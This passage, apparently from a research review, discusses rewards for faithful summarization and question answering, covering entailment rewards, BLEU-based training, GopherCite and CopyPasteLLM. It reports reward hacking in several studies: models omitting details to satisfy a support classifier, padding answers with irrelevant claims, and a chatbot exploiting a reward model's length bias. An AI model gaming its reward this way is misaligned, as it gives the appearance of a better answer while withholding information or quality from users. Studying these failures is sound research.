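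Using the classifier for reinforcement learning also worked better than using it to filter the training data. For the "filtered data" row, Roit and colleagues removed the 40% of training examples whose reference summaries the classifier rejected, then trained by imitation as usual. People found 31.3% of the resulting model's summaries supported, barely more than without the filter.

The reward still missed many errors. The classifier accepted almost 95% of the best model's summaries, while the raters accepted 57%. In 39 of the 100 summaries, a majority of raters found something unsupported. Roit and colleagues traced 28 of these cases to a small addition, such as a name, number, place or job title that the article didn't mention. The classifier had accepted most of these 28, perhaps because it relied on general world knowledge instead of the article. Training cannot remove errors that the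 reward doesn't penalize, so a better classifier might have produced a larger gain.

### What the summaries left out

The results are good evidence against the claim that a model will learn to copy before it learns anything else. But the better model's summaries were also 18% shorter, and some of the improvement came from saying less.

To see how this happened in the version with the stronger penalty, Roit and colleagues saved the model's summaries of 200 articles at regular intervals during training. They then picked 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict changed from one saved summary to the next, nearly always from unsupported to supported, and examined what the model had changed.

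In 27 of the 60 changes, the model had dropped a detail, such as a time, a place or a cause. One summary reported that two people had been arrested on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park. The next version left out the manslaughter and changed the boy's age from three to four, and the classifier accepted it. In another 13 cases, the model had replaced a detail with something more general. For example, it changed "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts, which is a real paraphrase but a vaguer one. In 16 cases, it had changed the main claim, and in 8 it had swapped one detail for another. Some cases fall into more than one group, so up to 40 of the 60 changes made the summary less specific.

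There is a simple reason why a source-support reward encourages this. If an article supports "A and B", it must also support A on its own. The probability that both are supported can therefore never be higher than the probability for A:

log P(A and B) = log P(A) + log P(B given A) ≤ log P(A)

An ideal checker never lowers a summary's score because the model deleted a detail. Suppose a model writes "Mill Road bridge shut for six months", but the article doesn't mention six months. The model could copy the article's sentence, or work out the reason for the closure and give that instead of the duration. But it would also get full marks if it just deleted "for six months", or if it wrote only "A bridge closed".

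Some omissions are improvements, since the training is meant to remove fabricated details. Most of the 60 changes made an unsupported summary acceptable to the classifier, so many of the deleted details were probably fabricated. Raters found the shorter summaries more salient as well as more concise, which suggests that they left out little of importance. But a summary with a false claim may also seem less salient, so the salience ratings are not fully separate from the ratings for support.

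Shortness alone could explain some of the gain. If every word has the same independent chance of introducing an error, and 27.3% of summaries with 21.69 words are fully supported, then cutting words at random to reach 17.72 would raise that share to about 35%. That accounts for about 7 of the 29 points gained. But the model did not cut at random. If it mostly cut the details most likely to be wrong, omission could account for much more of the gain. The published figures don't separate omission from better wording.

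The small T5 model omitted too much. With the stronger penalty, its entailment rate rose while its summaries shrank to half the length of the references. The models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters got only slightly shorter under the same settings. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger supervised model is a better anchor because it gives a low probability to summaries with hardly any information, which raises the KL penalty for writing them. They also found that summaries got shorter whenever they weakened that penalty. A run of the small model with different settings avoided the collapse and ended at 17.72 words, the same as the largest model.

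Size alone doesn't keep a model's answers from becoming too short. The 9-billion-parameter model that Pham and colleagues trained in 2026 is far more capable than T5, but without a KL penalty its answers also collapsed in length and left out things that people had asked for. The questions come with lists of correct short answers, and the share of these that appeared in the model's responses fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. With a KL penalty, the share fell only to 41.8%, and the responses averaged 60 words.

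The same thing happened in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on training models to answer questions reliably. The model learned to avoid errors by giving answers that were too brief or uninformative. The researchers added a reward for answers that a judge model rated as more informative than the original model's. This didn't help, possibly because the original model's long answers contained so many fabrications that the judge kept rating the short ones higher. It did help to reward the model for making as many claims as the original model had made.

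Rewarding a model for making claims has its own drawback, since it can encourage padding. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward without a relevance term produced answers that won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's answers, because some of the facts had little to do with the question. With a relevance term, the win rate rose to 54.4%, and the answers were 23.1 points more precise and 23% more detailed than the original model's. When the researchers put a much higher weight on detail, the model made 88% more factual claims than the original model and was still 22 points more precise, but its win rate fell to 45.7%.

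A relevance term may not be enough, either. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) retested a reward of this type and found that its relevance term contributed little. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Every method that produced long answers included such claims in about two fifths of them.

So omission is a second easy way to get a high score for support, and padding becomes a third when the reward counts supported claims. Most of these later experiments tested models on questions, where a short answer can easily leave out what the user wanted, while a one-sentence news summary has less content to omit.

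Models may still be able to improve without taking any of these routes. When Pham and colleagues gave a reward only for a model's own informative sentences, their largest model copied less, made fewer unsupported statements of its own, and wrote longer answers (109 words instead of 97, averaged over five sets of questions). This is the clearest recent evidence for the view, and unlike the T5 result, it can't be explained by shorter answers.

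### A reward for the whole summary

A source-support reward measures one quality, so only the KL penalty preserves the others. Stiennon and colleagues instead used a reward model trained on human preferences. Roit and colleagues compared the two approaches on Reddit posts, using published summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model.

| Summarizer (Reddit posts) | Entailed (%) | Coverage (%) | Density | Words |
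|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised T5 | 94.11 | 91.40 | 3.86 | 27.69 |
| T5 with entailment reward | 99.39 | 92.89 | 4.14 | 26.57 |
| Human-feedback model | 94.56 | 89.22 | 3.56 | 37.12 |

The human-feedback model copied slightly less than the supervised T5, and its summaries were about a third longer but no less faithful. The entailment reward made summaries more faithful, slightly more extractive and slightly shorter. Both rewards had roughly the effects one would expect, given what they measure. But Stiennon and colleagues did not start from the supervised T5, so some of the differences may come from the models rather than the rewards.

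Their own comparison does use the right starting point, and it also shows the larger model copying slightly less after the training. Their smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, copied slightly more. After the training, 53.3% of its word pairs also occurred in the post, compared with 49.0% for its supervised version. As with T5, the smaller model seems to have been more prone to taking an easy route.

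The human-feedback model avoided leaving out important information because people notice when it is missing. Labelers scored summaries on accuracy, coherence, overall quality and how much of the important information they included. The human-feedback model beat the supervised one on all four, with its largest lead on including important information. Labelers gave its summaries the highest overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model's.

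This reward had the opposite bias, towards length. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When the improved version was shorter, other people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Length explains about a third of the human-feedback model's lead over the supervised model. With length controlled for, labelers still preferred the human-feedback model's summaries to the reference summaries about 65% of the time.

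A learned reward also becomes unreliable if training optimizes it too hard. As Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher predicted preference went with lower actual preference. They found the same pattern when they generated many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Quality peaked earlier, and at a much lower level, when they selected summaries by ROUGE than when they used their reward models. These 2020 results suggested that word overlap with a reference text was a poor target for optimization.

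### Word overlap as a reward for following instructions

Five years later, Chang and colleagues got much better results from word overlap in *BLEUBERI*, which used BLEU as a reward for instruction following. They first checked whether BLEU agrees with people. They took about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared, had strong language models write reference answers to the same prompts, and counted how often users had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

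With five reference answers per prompt, BLEU agreed with users 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer agreed with them 65.1% of the time, and a learned reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7%. The paper gives two conflicting figures for a larger reward model with 27 billion parameters, 75.6% and 77.6%, so BLEU was 1.4 to 3.4 points behind it.

One of their examples suggests why BLEU works despite being so crude. A user asked for the world population in 2000, in English and in Ukrainian. An answer in both languages with the correct figure of 6.1 billion scored 0.18, and an answer with a wrong figure scored 0.10. Names and numbers must match the reference exactly to count, so BLEU can detect some factual errors as long as the reference is right. It did badly on mathematics, where there are many ways to write the same answer.

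They trained the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). They chose the 5,000 prompts, from a pool of 50,000, on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward was its BLEU score against the reference answer. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, all graded by another language model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
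|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Supervised, one pass over the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning with BLEU came within 1.3 points of using the learned reward model and beat supervised training by 4.6 points. But the supervised model had made only one pass through the data, with far fewer training steps. When Chang and colleagues gave supervised training the same number of steps, it beat BLEU on both Qwen models and matched it on Llama. They note that no comparison between the two methods is completely fair, but it is hard to argue from these scores that reinforcement learning with BLEU is better than imitating the same reference answers for longer.

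The results also depended on the training data. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, training on the hardest prompts gave an average of 45.3, while training on the easiest gave 33.4, slightly below the untrained model. With reference answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than any in the table, the average was only 34.6. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, but the model's answers were cut off at 512 during training, so even a perfect imitation would often have been too short to score well.

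Creative writing should be hard for BLEU to reward because a good story need not share any words with the reference. On the creative tasks in one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 after training with BLEU, 67.2 with the learned reward model and 60.4 after one pass of supervised training. The learned reward model beat BLEU by 3.1 points for the smaller Qwen model, and BLEU beat it by the same margin for Llama. These scores give no sign that BLEU made the models much less creative than the alternatives did.

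### Were the answers more factual?

Chang and colleagues measured fabrication with VeriScore, a program that breaks an answer into separate claims and looks for evidence for each one with a web search. If an answer makes C claims and the search supports S of them, then

precision = S / C

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

where K is the typical number of claims in an answer to that kind of question. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. An answer can't get a high F1@K just by being short, since it needs K supported claims for full recall.

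| Questions | Precision: supervised | Precision: reward model | Precision: BLEU | F1@K: supervised | F1@K: reward model | F1@K: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 57.2 | 56.0 | 63.9 | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | 82.6 | 81.6 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 48.4 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The model trained with BLEU had the highest precision on all three sets of questions, and the highest F1@K on two. Its answers were also longer than the supervised model's on all three, so its precision did not come from leaving things out. BLEU's brevity penalty probably helped prevent such omissions. It cuts the score by 63% when an output is half as long as its reference, whereas a source-support reward doesn't penalize short outputs.

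BLEU's lead in precision is small on LongFact and AskHistorians, at 1.0 to 4.4 points, and each had only 100 questions. The table also has no figures for the model before training, so it shows that BLEU led to fewer fabrications than two other ways of training, but not that it reduced fabrication. About half the claims in the AskHistorians answers had no support, whichever reward the researchers used.

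The human comparison is similarly modest, showing that neither model was obviously better. Two of the paper's authors, who hadn't set up the test or seen any outputs before, compared 120 pairs of answers from the models trained with BLEU and with the learned reward model. One found the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. The second annotator preferred the reward model's answer in the remaining 47.5% and, depending on the number of ties, may have preferred it more often than BLEU's. Where both annotators had a clear preference, they agreed only moderately more than expected by chance.

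### What a model can learn from a hidden reference

*BLEUBERI* doesn't refute the view that fewer fabrications mostly means more copying. That view is about models given a source document, and the model in *BLEUBERI* had almost nothing to copy from. If the same reward were applied to summaries, and the reference summaries were fairly extractive, the model might well learn to copy from the article.

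Part of what the model learned was style. When asked for the age of the oldest verified living person, all three trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B named Kane Tanaka and gave a full date of birth. The supervised version gave March 5, 1903, the reward-model version March 21 and the BLEU version July 2. VeriScore marked all three dates as wrong. An answer of this kind normally includes a date of birth, and the models supplied a date whether or not they had learned the correct one. A reward for word overlap does little to prevent this, because an answer with a wrong date can still match most of the reference's words.

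However, not all of the new behaviour came from the references. After training with BLEU, Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the reference answers contain the word. Chang and colleagues think the BLEU training amplified a weak habit from the model's earlier training. This fits the third step of the argument for the copying view, that reinforcement learning strengthens habits a model already has. Copying could be such a habit when the prompt includes a document.

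A hidden reference can also make it harder for a model to exploit its reward. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes training a chatbot to be an empathetic companion. The first reward model scored each reply on its own. After about 3,000 training samples, the chatbot began to exploit the reward model's bias toward long replies, and both reply length and reward rose rapidly. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a higher reward without doing the task better. In another run, the reward was the estimated probability that the reply was better than a good reference reply, and the hacking started later, at about 4,000 samples.

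The reference delayed the problem by about a third but didn't prevent it. This is unsurprising, because a judge that rates long replies higher will also tend to rate a reply above a shorter reference. The reward was not based on word overlap, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure fabrication. Their result shows that comparison with a fixed text can make training somewhat more stable, but not that rewards can reduce fabrication without copying.

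The choice of word-overlap score also matters. In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about audiobook recordings and tried several overlap scores as the reward, including METEOR, another measure of similarity to a reference text.

| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
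| Supervised | 40.88 | 65.13 | 64.64 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.90 | 68.56 | 68.48 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-1 | 38.81 | 68.87 | 60.65 |
| GRPO with METEOR | 37.69 | 66.99 | 70.25 |

Each reward produced the best result on its own score, usually with a tradeoff on the others. Training with ROUGE-1 instead of BLEU raised the ROUGE-1 score by 0.31 points and lowered the BLEU score by 6.09. The model trained with ROUGE-1 also did worse than the supervised model on the other two scores. All three should have gone up if it had only become better at giving the reference answer, so some of what it learned must have been specific to ROUGE-1. The BLEU reward had the best average and improved every score over supervised training, so it seems the safest of these rewards, at least for this task.

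This study is more relevant to the dispute than *BLEUBERI* is because the model had source recordings whose words it could have repeated. But Elmakies and colleagues only measured how similar the answers were to the reference answers, not how much the model repeated from the recordings or whether the recordings supported what it said.

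## The view that copying is the right behaviour

People who hold the first two views see copying as a drawback and disagree about whether a model can avoid it. People who hold the third view think a model should often copy. If a doctor asks for the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug and the official leaflet gives it in one sentence, rewording that sentence gains little and may introduce an error.

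*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such an error. A web page recommended a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 of a pregnancy, and added that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A language model told the user to book between weeks 20 and 32 "for the best pictures". The range came from the page, but the model attached it to the wrong claim. Copying either half of the original sentence would have avoided the mistake.

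Whether copying is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. On Pham and colleagues' ambiguous factual questions, Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences were unsupported 11.1 points more often than its copied ones. Taken at face value, this means that copying instead of rewriting prevents one unsupported sentence in every nine. Copying is therefore worthwhile if an unsupported sentence does more than nine times as much harm as a good rewording does good. On ClapNQ, where the gap was only 2.5 points, the harm would have to be 40 times as large. Copying is clearly justified on both datasets' figures if the error would be a wrong drug dose, but not if it would only be a clumsy film recommendation.

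A reader can also verify copied wording by searching for it in the document. A citation after a paraphrase gives less assurance, because the reader still has to judge whether the cited page supports the claim. Long and colleagues add that models that cite sources often write things inconsistent with those sources. They are thinking mainly of medicine, where a doctor may not know enough about a rare disease to notice a wrong answer, and many patients ask chatbots without seeing a doctor.

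### Answers with a quote attached

Several years earlier, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model to quote its sources. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes the model, GopherCite, which had 280 billion parameters and answered questions from web pages found through Google. It wrote an answer in its own words, followed by a passage from one of the pages. While it wrote the passage, the program allowed only words that continued an exact quote, so the model could not fabricate a quote.

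Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quote was enough to show that the whole answer was true. They also compared answers in pairs and chose the one they preferred. Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on about 33,000 of these comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning and to pick the best of many sampled answers.

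The best version of GopherCite gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation. Much of this came from sampling several answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. On the factual questions, the first answer from the same supervised model passed 50.4% of the time, while the best of 64 passed 80.0%. When GopherCite declined the roughly 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the share of good answers among the rest rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations.

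GopherCite kept its quote separate from its answer, so the answer could still be a paraphrase. Long and colleagues go further by putting the copied wording in the answer itself.

### A correlation across six models

Long and colleagues first examined 839 questions from RAGTruth, each with answers from six 2023 models in which people had marked every unsupported passage. They used coverage and density to measure how much the answers copied, and found that the models that copied more fabricated less.

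Niu and colleagues found 0.06 fabricated passages per 100 words in GPT-4's answers and 0.12 in GPT-3.5's, compared with 0.40 to 0.59 for three Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B. This is weak evidence that copying caused the difference, because the GPT models were more capable in most respects and might have fabricated less regardless of how much they copied. Pham and colleagues provide better evidence because they compare copied sentences with other sentences by the same model.

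Part of the correlation also comes from how the passages were labelled. Niu and colleagues counted true statements, such as the correct name of a local officer, as fabrications if the source text didn't mention them. They did this because models often get such details wrong. A model that adds correct facts from its own knowledge will therefore have lower coverage and more marked passages, even if nothing it wrote is false.

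### Three ways to make a model copy

To produce examples of good copying, Long and colleagues wrote three sets of prompts.

- CP-Order has a model extract every relevant sentence from the source text, word for word, and then put the sentences in a sensible order.
- CP-Link does the same but lets the model add transitions of up to 15 words between the sentences.
- CP-Refine uses two roles. A "writer" drafts an answer that copies heavily, a "reviewer" criticizes its copying, faithfulness and relevance, and the writer revises it.

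The refinement stops after five rounds, or earlier if the answer reaches 0.99 on a copying score:

score = 0.6 × coverage + min(density^(1/4) / 4, 0.4)

The density term reaches its maximum of 0.4 at a density of about 6.6, so an answer needs coverage of at least 98% to stop the loop early. Long and colleagues call this a "soft" constraint, but it still requires nearly complete copying.

In the Mill Road bridge example, the copied sentence scores 1.0, the faithful paraphrase 0.56 and the fabrication 0.52. The score therefore hardly distinguishes the paraphrase from an invented six-month closure, and the method has to rely on other checks to tell them apart.

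The table compares the prompts using DeepSeek-V3's answers to RAGTruth questions. "Supported" is an automatic checker's score. The two ratings are calculated like chess ratings, from a judge model's comparisons of pairs of answers, and a higher rating means fewer errors. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the wording, and is usually lower for smoother text.

| Prompt | Supported | Rating: altered details | Rating: false links | Perplexity |
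|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, told to use only the source | 59.6 | 1417 | 1449 | 27.5 |
| Ordinary, with citations | 64.5 | 1511 | 1566 | 34.6 |
| CP-Order | 92.9 | 1579 | 1555 | 59.1 |
| CP-Link | 72.5 | 1383 | 1360 | 34.2 |
| CP-Refine | 90.0 | 1610 | 1570 | 22.6 |

Strict copying made the text clearly less fluent. The reordered sentences had more than twice the perplexity of the ordinary answer, probably because sentences from different parts of a document seldom follow from one another. CP-Refine avoided this problem and still scored almost as well for support. Perplexity is only a rough measure of how a human reader would judge the text.

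CP-Link did worst on both ratings, although it was supposed to add no facts. When a model joins two copied sentences with a phrase such as "as a result", it makes its own claim about how they relate, so it evidently still needs to understand how they fit together. CP-Link also rated poorly with Llama-3.1-8B, averaging 1387 over three sets of questions, against 1536 for the ordinary prompt. With Mistral-7B, however, it rated higher than both ordinary prompts.

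### From prompts to CopyPasteLLM

These prompts need several calls to a model for each answer, so Long and colleagues used them to create data for training smaller models to copy without special prompting. They call the result CopyPasteLLM, and they published the method in October 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026.

1. DeepSeek-V3 writes six answers to each question, three with ordinary prompts and three with the copying prompts.
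2. Automatic filters discard answers that have too little support in the source text, copy too little, stray from the question or read badly.
3. A judge model compares the remaining answers in pairs, looking for altered details and false links, and the best one becomes the preferred answer.
4. If the dataset supplies a correct answer, the program appends it to the preferred answer. It appends wrong answers to the other copying answers.
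5. Direct preference optimization trains the small model to favour the preferred answer over each of the others.

The training set came from 365 questions, while Context-DPO, the strongest rival method, used 18,000 training examples. But each question yielded about five pairs of answers, so the model learned from roughly 1,800 comparisons. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, wrote the answers used to train models with 7 or 8 billion. Using so few questions is still impressive, but the small models had more help than that number suggests.

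The main results are for FaithEval, a set of questions whose source texts contradict well-known facts. The table shows five methods applied to Llama-3-8B. "Correct choice" is the share of questions where the model picked the right option, and "correct in writing" is the share of written answers that contained the expected answer. The last three columns are medians for the written answers.

| Method | Correct choice (%) | Correct in writing (%) | Coverage | Density | Tokens |
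|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use only the source | 67.1 | 34.2 | 0.55 | 2.7 | 199 |
| Canoe (reinforcement learning) | 71.4 | 34.0 | 0.55 | 2.7 | 198 |
| CoCoLex (copying encouraged during writing) | 69.2 | 17.9 | 0.99 | 50.1 | 75 |
| Context-DPO | 80.2 | 36.7 | 0.63 | 4.2 | 160 |
| CopyPasteLLM | 92.8 | 37.2 | 0.84 | 10.5 | 126 |

CopyPasteLLM beat Context-DPO by 12.6 points on multiple-choice questions, but the model had to reply with a single letter, so it neither copied nor paraphrased anything. When it wrote out its answers, its lead was only half a point. Long and colleagues note that the expected answers are long and hard to match exactly, which lowers every method's score and may hide a real difference. On Mistral-7B, CopyPasteLLM's written answers scored 6.4 points higher than those of the next best method.

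The CoCoLex row is evidence against copying for its own sake, since a model also has to find the right passage. CoCoLex's answers consisted almost entirely of copied text, in long runs, but contained the expected answer only half as often as answers from the plain prompt. Long and colleagues call this "blind copying".

The comparison with Context-DPO is not quite even, because 241 of CopyPasteLLM's 365 training questions came from FaithEval's own counterfactual set. Long and colleagues removed those questions from the test, but CopyPasteLLM had still been trained on questions of the same kind, and Context-DPO had not. ConFiQA, another set with false source texts, is a better test of whether the training carries over, because CopyPasteLLM was not trained on any of it. On Llama-3-8B, its accuracy there was 80.9% to 86.8%, depending on the subset, which is 5 to 9 points above the best of the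 other methods not trained on ConFiQA.

Accuracy also improved with ordinary, accurate source texts, where following the text also means telling the truth. Averaged over three models and four sets of questions, it rose from 90.3% to 95.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions that need several steps of reasoning. On one such set, Mistral-7B rose from 71.2% to 91.9%. These results are compared only with the untrained models, so another kind of training might have helped as much.

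The gains from copying depended on how clearly the text answered the question. PubMedQA asks questions about biomedical abstracts, and its creators recorded whether experts had agreed on the answer at once or had to negotiate. Where the experts had agreed, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.5% with the ordinary prompt to 86.9%. The gains were smaller where they had negotiated, which is where a reader most needs help interpreting the evidence. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3% on those questions, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell slightly. Long and colleagues expected this, since an abstract with only indirect evidence may have no sentence that settles the question.

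### A test of obedience

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) built the counterfactual set in *FaithEval* from school science questions with three to five options. For each question, a language model wrote several paragraphs of fabricated evidence for a false answer, for example that wood is magnetic. That false answer is scored as correct. They kept a text only if it contained all the words of that answer, which makes the set unusually well suited to copying.

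Without the texts, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. With them, it gave the text's false answer only 47.5% of the time, and Ming and colleagues treat the difference as a failure of faithfulness. The prompt told the model to use only the information provided, and people who read the texts could find the expected answer 95% of the time, so by that standard GPT-4o did not follow its instructions. But CopyPasteLLM gave the text's answer 92.8% of the time, and each time it endorsed a false statement.

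Testing models with false texts is useful because it shows whether they rely on the text or on what they already know. When the two agree, a correct answer doesn't reveal which one a model used. A false text can also stand in for true information that the model hasn't seen, such as a hospital protocol that changed last month. A model that stuck to the old protocol from memory would be dangerous, and a high score on FaithEval suggests that a model would follow the new one.

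The test treats a new protocol and a forged one alike, so a high score doesn't show that a model can tell them apart. Following supplied text uncritically now seems to be the more pressing risk in medicine. In 2026 tests, frontier models mostly accepted false medical evidence, even when it recommended a toxic substance, and answered without any warning.

### What the appended answers taught

Because the program appended answers to the training examples, the model could learn both to copy and to end with whatever answer the source text supports. For the 241 questions from FaithEval, about two thirds of the training questions, the appended "correct" answer was actually false. The "wrong" answers, which the model learned to avoid, may have included the true one. These questions therefore directly trained the model to agree with a false text.

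Long and colleagues tested how much each part of the method contributed by training Llama-3.1-8B without it and evaluating the model on ConFiQA's false texts. In one version, they left out the copying answers and used the best ordinary answers as the preferred ones. This did worse than the full method on all three subsets, so the copying examples seem to help.

In the other version, Long and colleagues kept the copying answers but appended nothing. Accuracy dropped sharply, often to near the level of the untrained model. On the simplest subset, the model still mentioned the expected answer fairly often but didn't choose it at the end. They explain that without the appended answers, the training improves the style of the reasoning but doesn't teach the model to commit to a conclusion.

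That explanation is plausible, but it weakens the claim that copying itself makes a model trust its source. The main accuracy score measures which answer a model commits to, and examples of copying alone barely improved it. It seems fairer to say that copying examples add some benefit to training that already teaches the model which side to take.

### When the source text is wrong

Long and colleagues also looked for changes inside the model. They had it answer questions with and without the source text, and at each step they checked whether its most likely next words came from the text or from its answer without the text. After training, the model gave more weight to words from the text, and did so earlier in its answers. It gave less weight to words from its own knowledge.

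They then compared the model's internal activity before and after training. It had changed a lot for words from the model's own knowledge but hardly at all for words from the text. They infer that the training suppresses the model's own knowledge instead of making the model better at reading the text. This evidence is suggestive at best because it rests on matching words and on a two-dimensional map of very complex activity. It does fit the results on false texts, where a model's own knowledge only interferes.

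Outside such tests, a model often needs its own knowledge to notice a misprint or a hoax. If training suppresses that knowledge, the model will copy a wrong dose as readily as a right one. Long and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that the method may reproduce biased or incorrect material word for word, and they recommend human oversight. However, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that making models more factual can make them less faithful to the text they receive.

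This problem had already appeared with real web pages, in GopherCite. Menick and colleagues tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative, close to the 21.2% for the original model, which provided no quotes.

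Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quote makes such errors more likely. If no web page says that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, a model has nothing to quote to support the true answer, but it can easily quote the slogan. Some true statements are hard to support with any short quote. For example, showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require listing every president's occupations.

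The case for copying is therefore strongest where someone has already vetted the documents, as with drug leaflets or statutes, and much weaker for pages from a web search. It also assumes that the documents contain the answer. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle when they don't, and suggest that a future version could first assess whether the text is sufficient. Researchers are still working on ways to encourage copying, and *CoDA* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does so by adjusting a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one.

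### True sentences that mislead

Even a reliable document can mislead when a model quotes only parts of it. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) studied 16 programs that summarize news by extracting sentences or parts of sentences. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, checked 1,600 summaries of 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries.

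| Problem | What goes wrong | Summaries affected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "he" or "that" now refers to something else | 3.9 |
| Incomplete coreference | The reader can't tell what such a word refers to | 15.4 |
| Incorrect discourse | Two extracts seem to have a connection that the article doesn't make | 1.1 |
| Incomplete discourse | An extract needs a missing neighbour, as when it starts with "but" | 10.7 |
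| Other misleading information | The selection gives a biased or wrong impression | 4.9 |

One article described an Indian army team's plan to collect rubbish on Mount Everest. It also mentioned that more than 200 people had died trying to climb the mountain. A summary used exact quotes from the article but placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", so the climbers seemed to have died while collecting rubbish.

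These results don't overturn the case for copying, because most of the problems are less serious than fabrication. Only the two "incorrect" categories involve claims that the article doesn't support, and together they affect at most 5% of summaries. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that about 30% of abstractive summaries of the same kind of article contained unsupported claims. Current models paraphrase much better, so copying probably has a smaller advantage now.

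The rates could be higher for CP-Order because it rearranges its extracts, whereas the 16 programs kept theirs in the order of the article. Rearranging gives a word such as "this" more chances to end up after the wrong sentence. Medical texts seem to have these problems too. Zhang and colleagues found two incorrect and five incomplete coreferences in 23 extracted summaries of medical papers, along with one discourse problem of each type.

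Small edits can fix some misleading extracts. Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple program that replaces a misleading pronoun or phrase with the name it stood for in the article, and it corrected 16 of 28 cases. The repaired sentence is more faithful than the original extract, but it would score lower on a strict measure of copying because it is no longer an exact quote.

Cherry-picking is harder to fix. Menick and colleagues give the example of a model that cites one study when several others have failed to replicate it. GopherCite's reward model couldn't have detected this because Menick and colleagues gave it only the quote, not the rest of the page, so that it would judge the same material as the human raters. They suggest training a second model to look for quotes that count against the answer.

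A reward for overlap with the reference summary would have favoured the most misleading extracts. Of the 16 programs, the two with the most problems chose their extracts to get the highest possible ROUGE score against the reference. They tended to take sentences from the middle of an article, where words such as "he" and "but" depend on what came before. The program that took the first three sentences had the fewest problems.

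Automatic support checkers did little better at spotting the problems. Two that estimate entailment had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.05 with the annotators' overall judgments, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These checkers assess sentences or smaller parts one at a time, and the article fully supports each extract in the Everest summary when it is taken alone.

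## Whether the reward scores support or only matching words

The three views disagree first about what a reward measures. The effect of a source-support reward depends largely on how well the checker recognizes support. The effect of a reference-overlap reward on fabrication varies because it pushes a model to imitate its reference texts, which may copy from the source, reword it carefully or add facts that it doesn't contain.

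The formula for ROUGE-1 F1 shows why. Take a summary that scores F, and suppose the model adds one word, with a probability q that it matches a word of the reference not yet matched. The word adds 2q to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, so the expected score goes up if

q > F / 2

The largest supervised T5 model on XSum scores about 0.45, so adding a guessed word raises its score if the word has more than a 23% chance of matching the reference. This threshold doesn't depend on the source text, so copied and invented words are rewarded equally if they are equally likely to be in the reference.

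### References that mostly copy

The reference summaries for CNN and Daily Mail articles are the publishers' bullet-point highlights, which Roit and colleagues describe as mostly excerpts copied from the article. Using the article's words is therefore usually the best way to match them. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) lists a ROUGE-1 score of 39.2 for printing an article's first three sentences. The paper's supervised model, trained on 287,000 examples, scored 38.3.

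The highlights do contain some new wording, though. One of the paper's examples is an article about the racing driver Jenson Button missing the Bahrain Grand Prix because of a car fault. One sentence of the reference repeats the article's sentence about Lewis Hamilton almost word for word. Another shortens a sentence to "Button denied 100th race start for McLaren after ERS failure", in which most of the word pairs are new. A reward based on these references should therefore favour a lot of copying but also give some credit for condensing.

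### References that add facts

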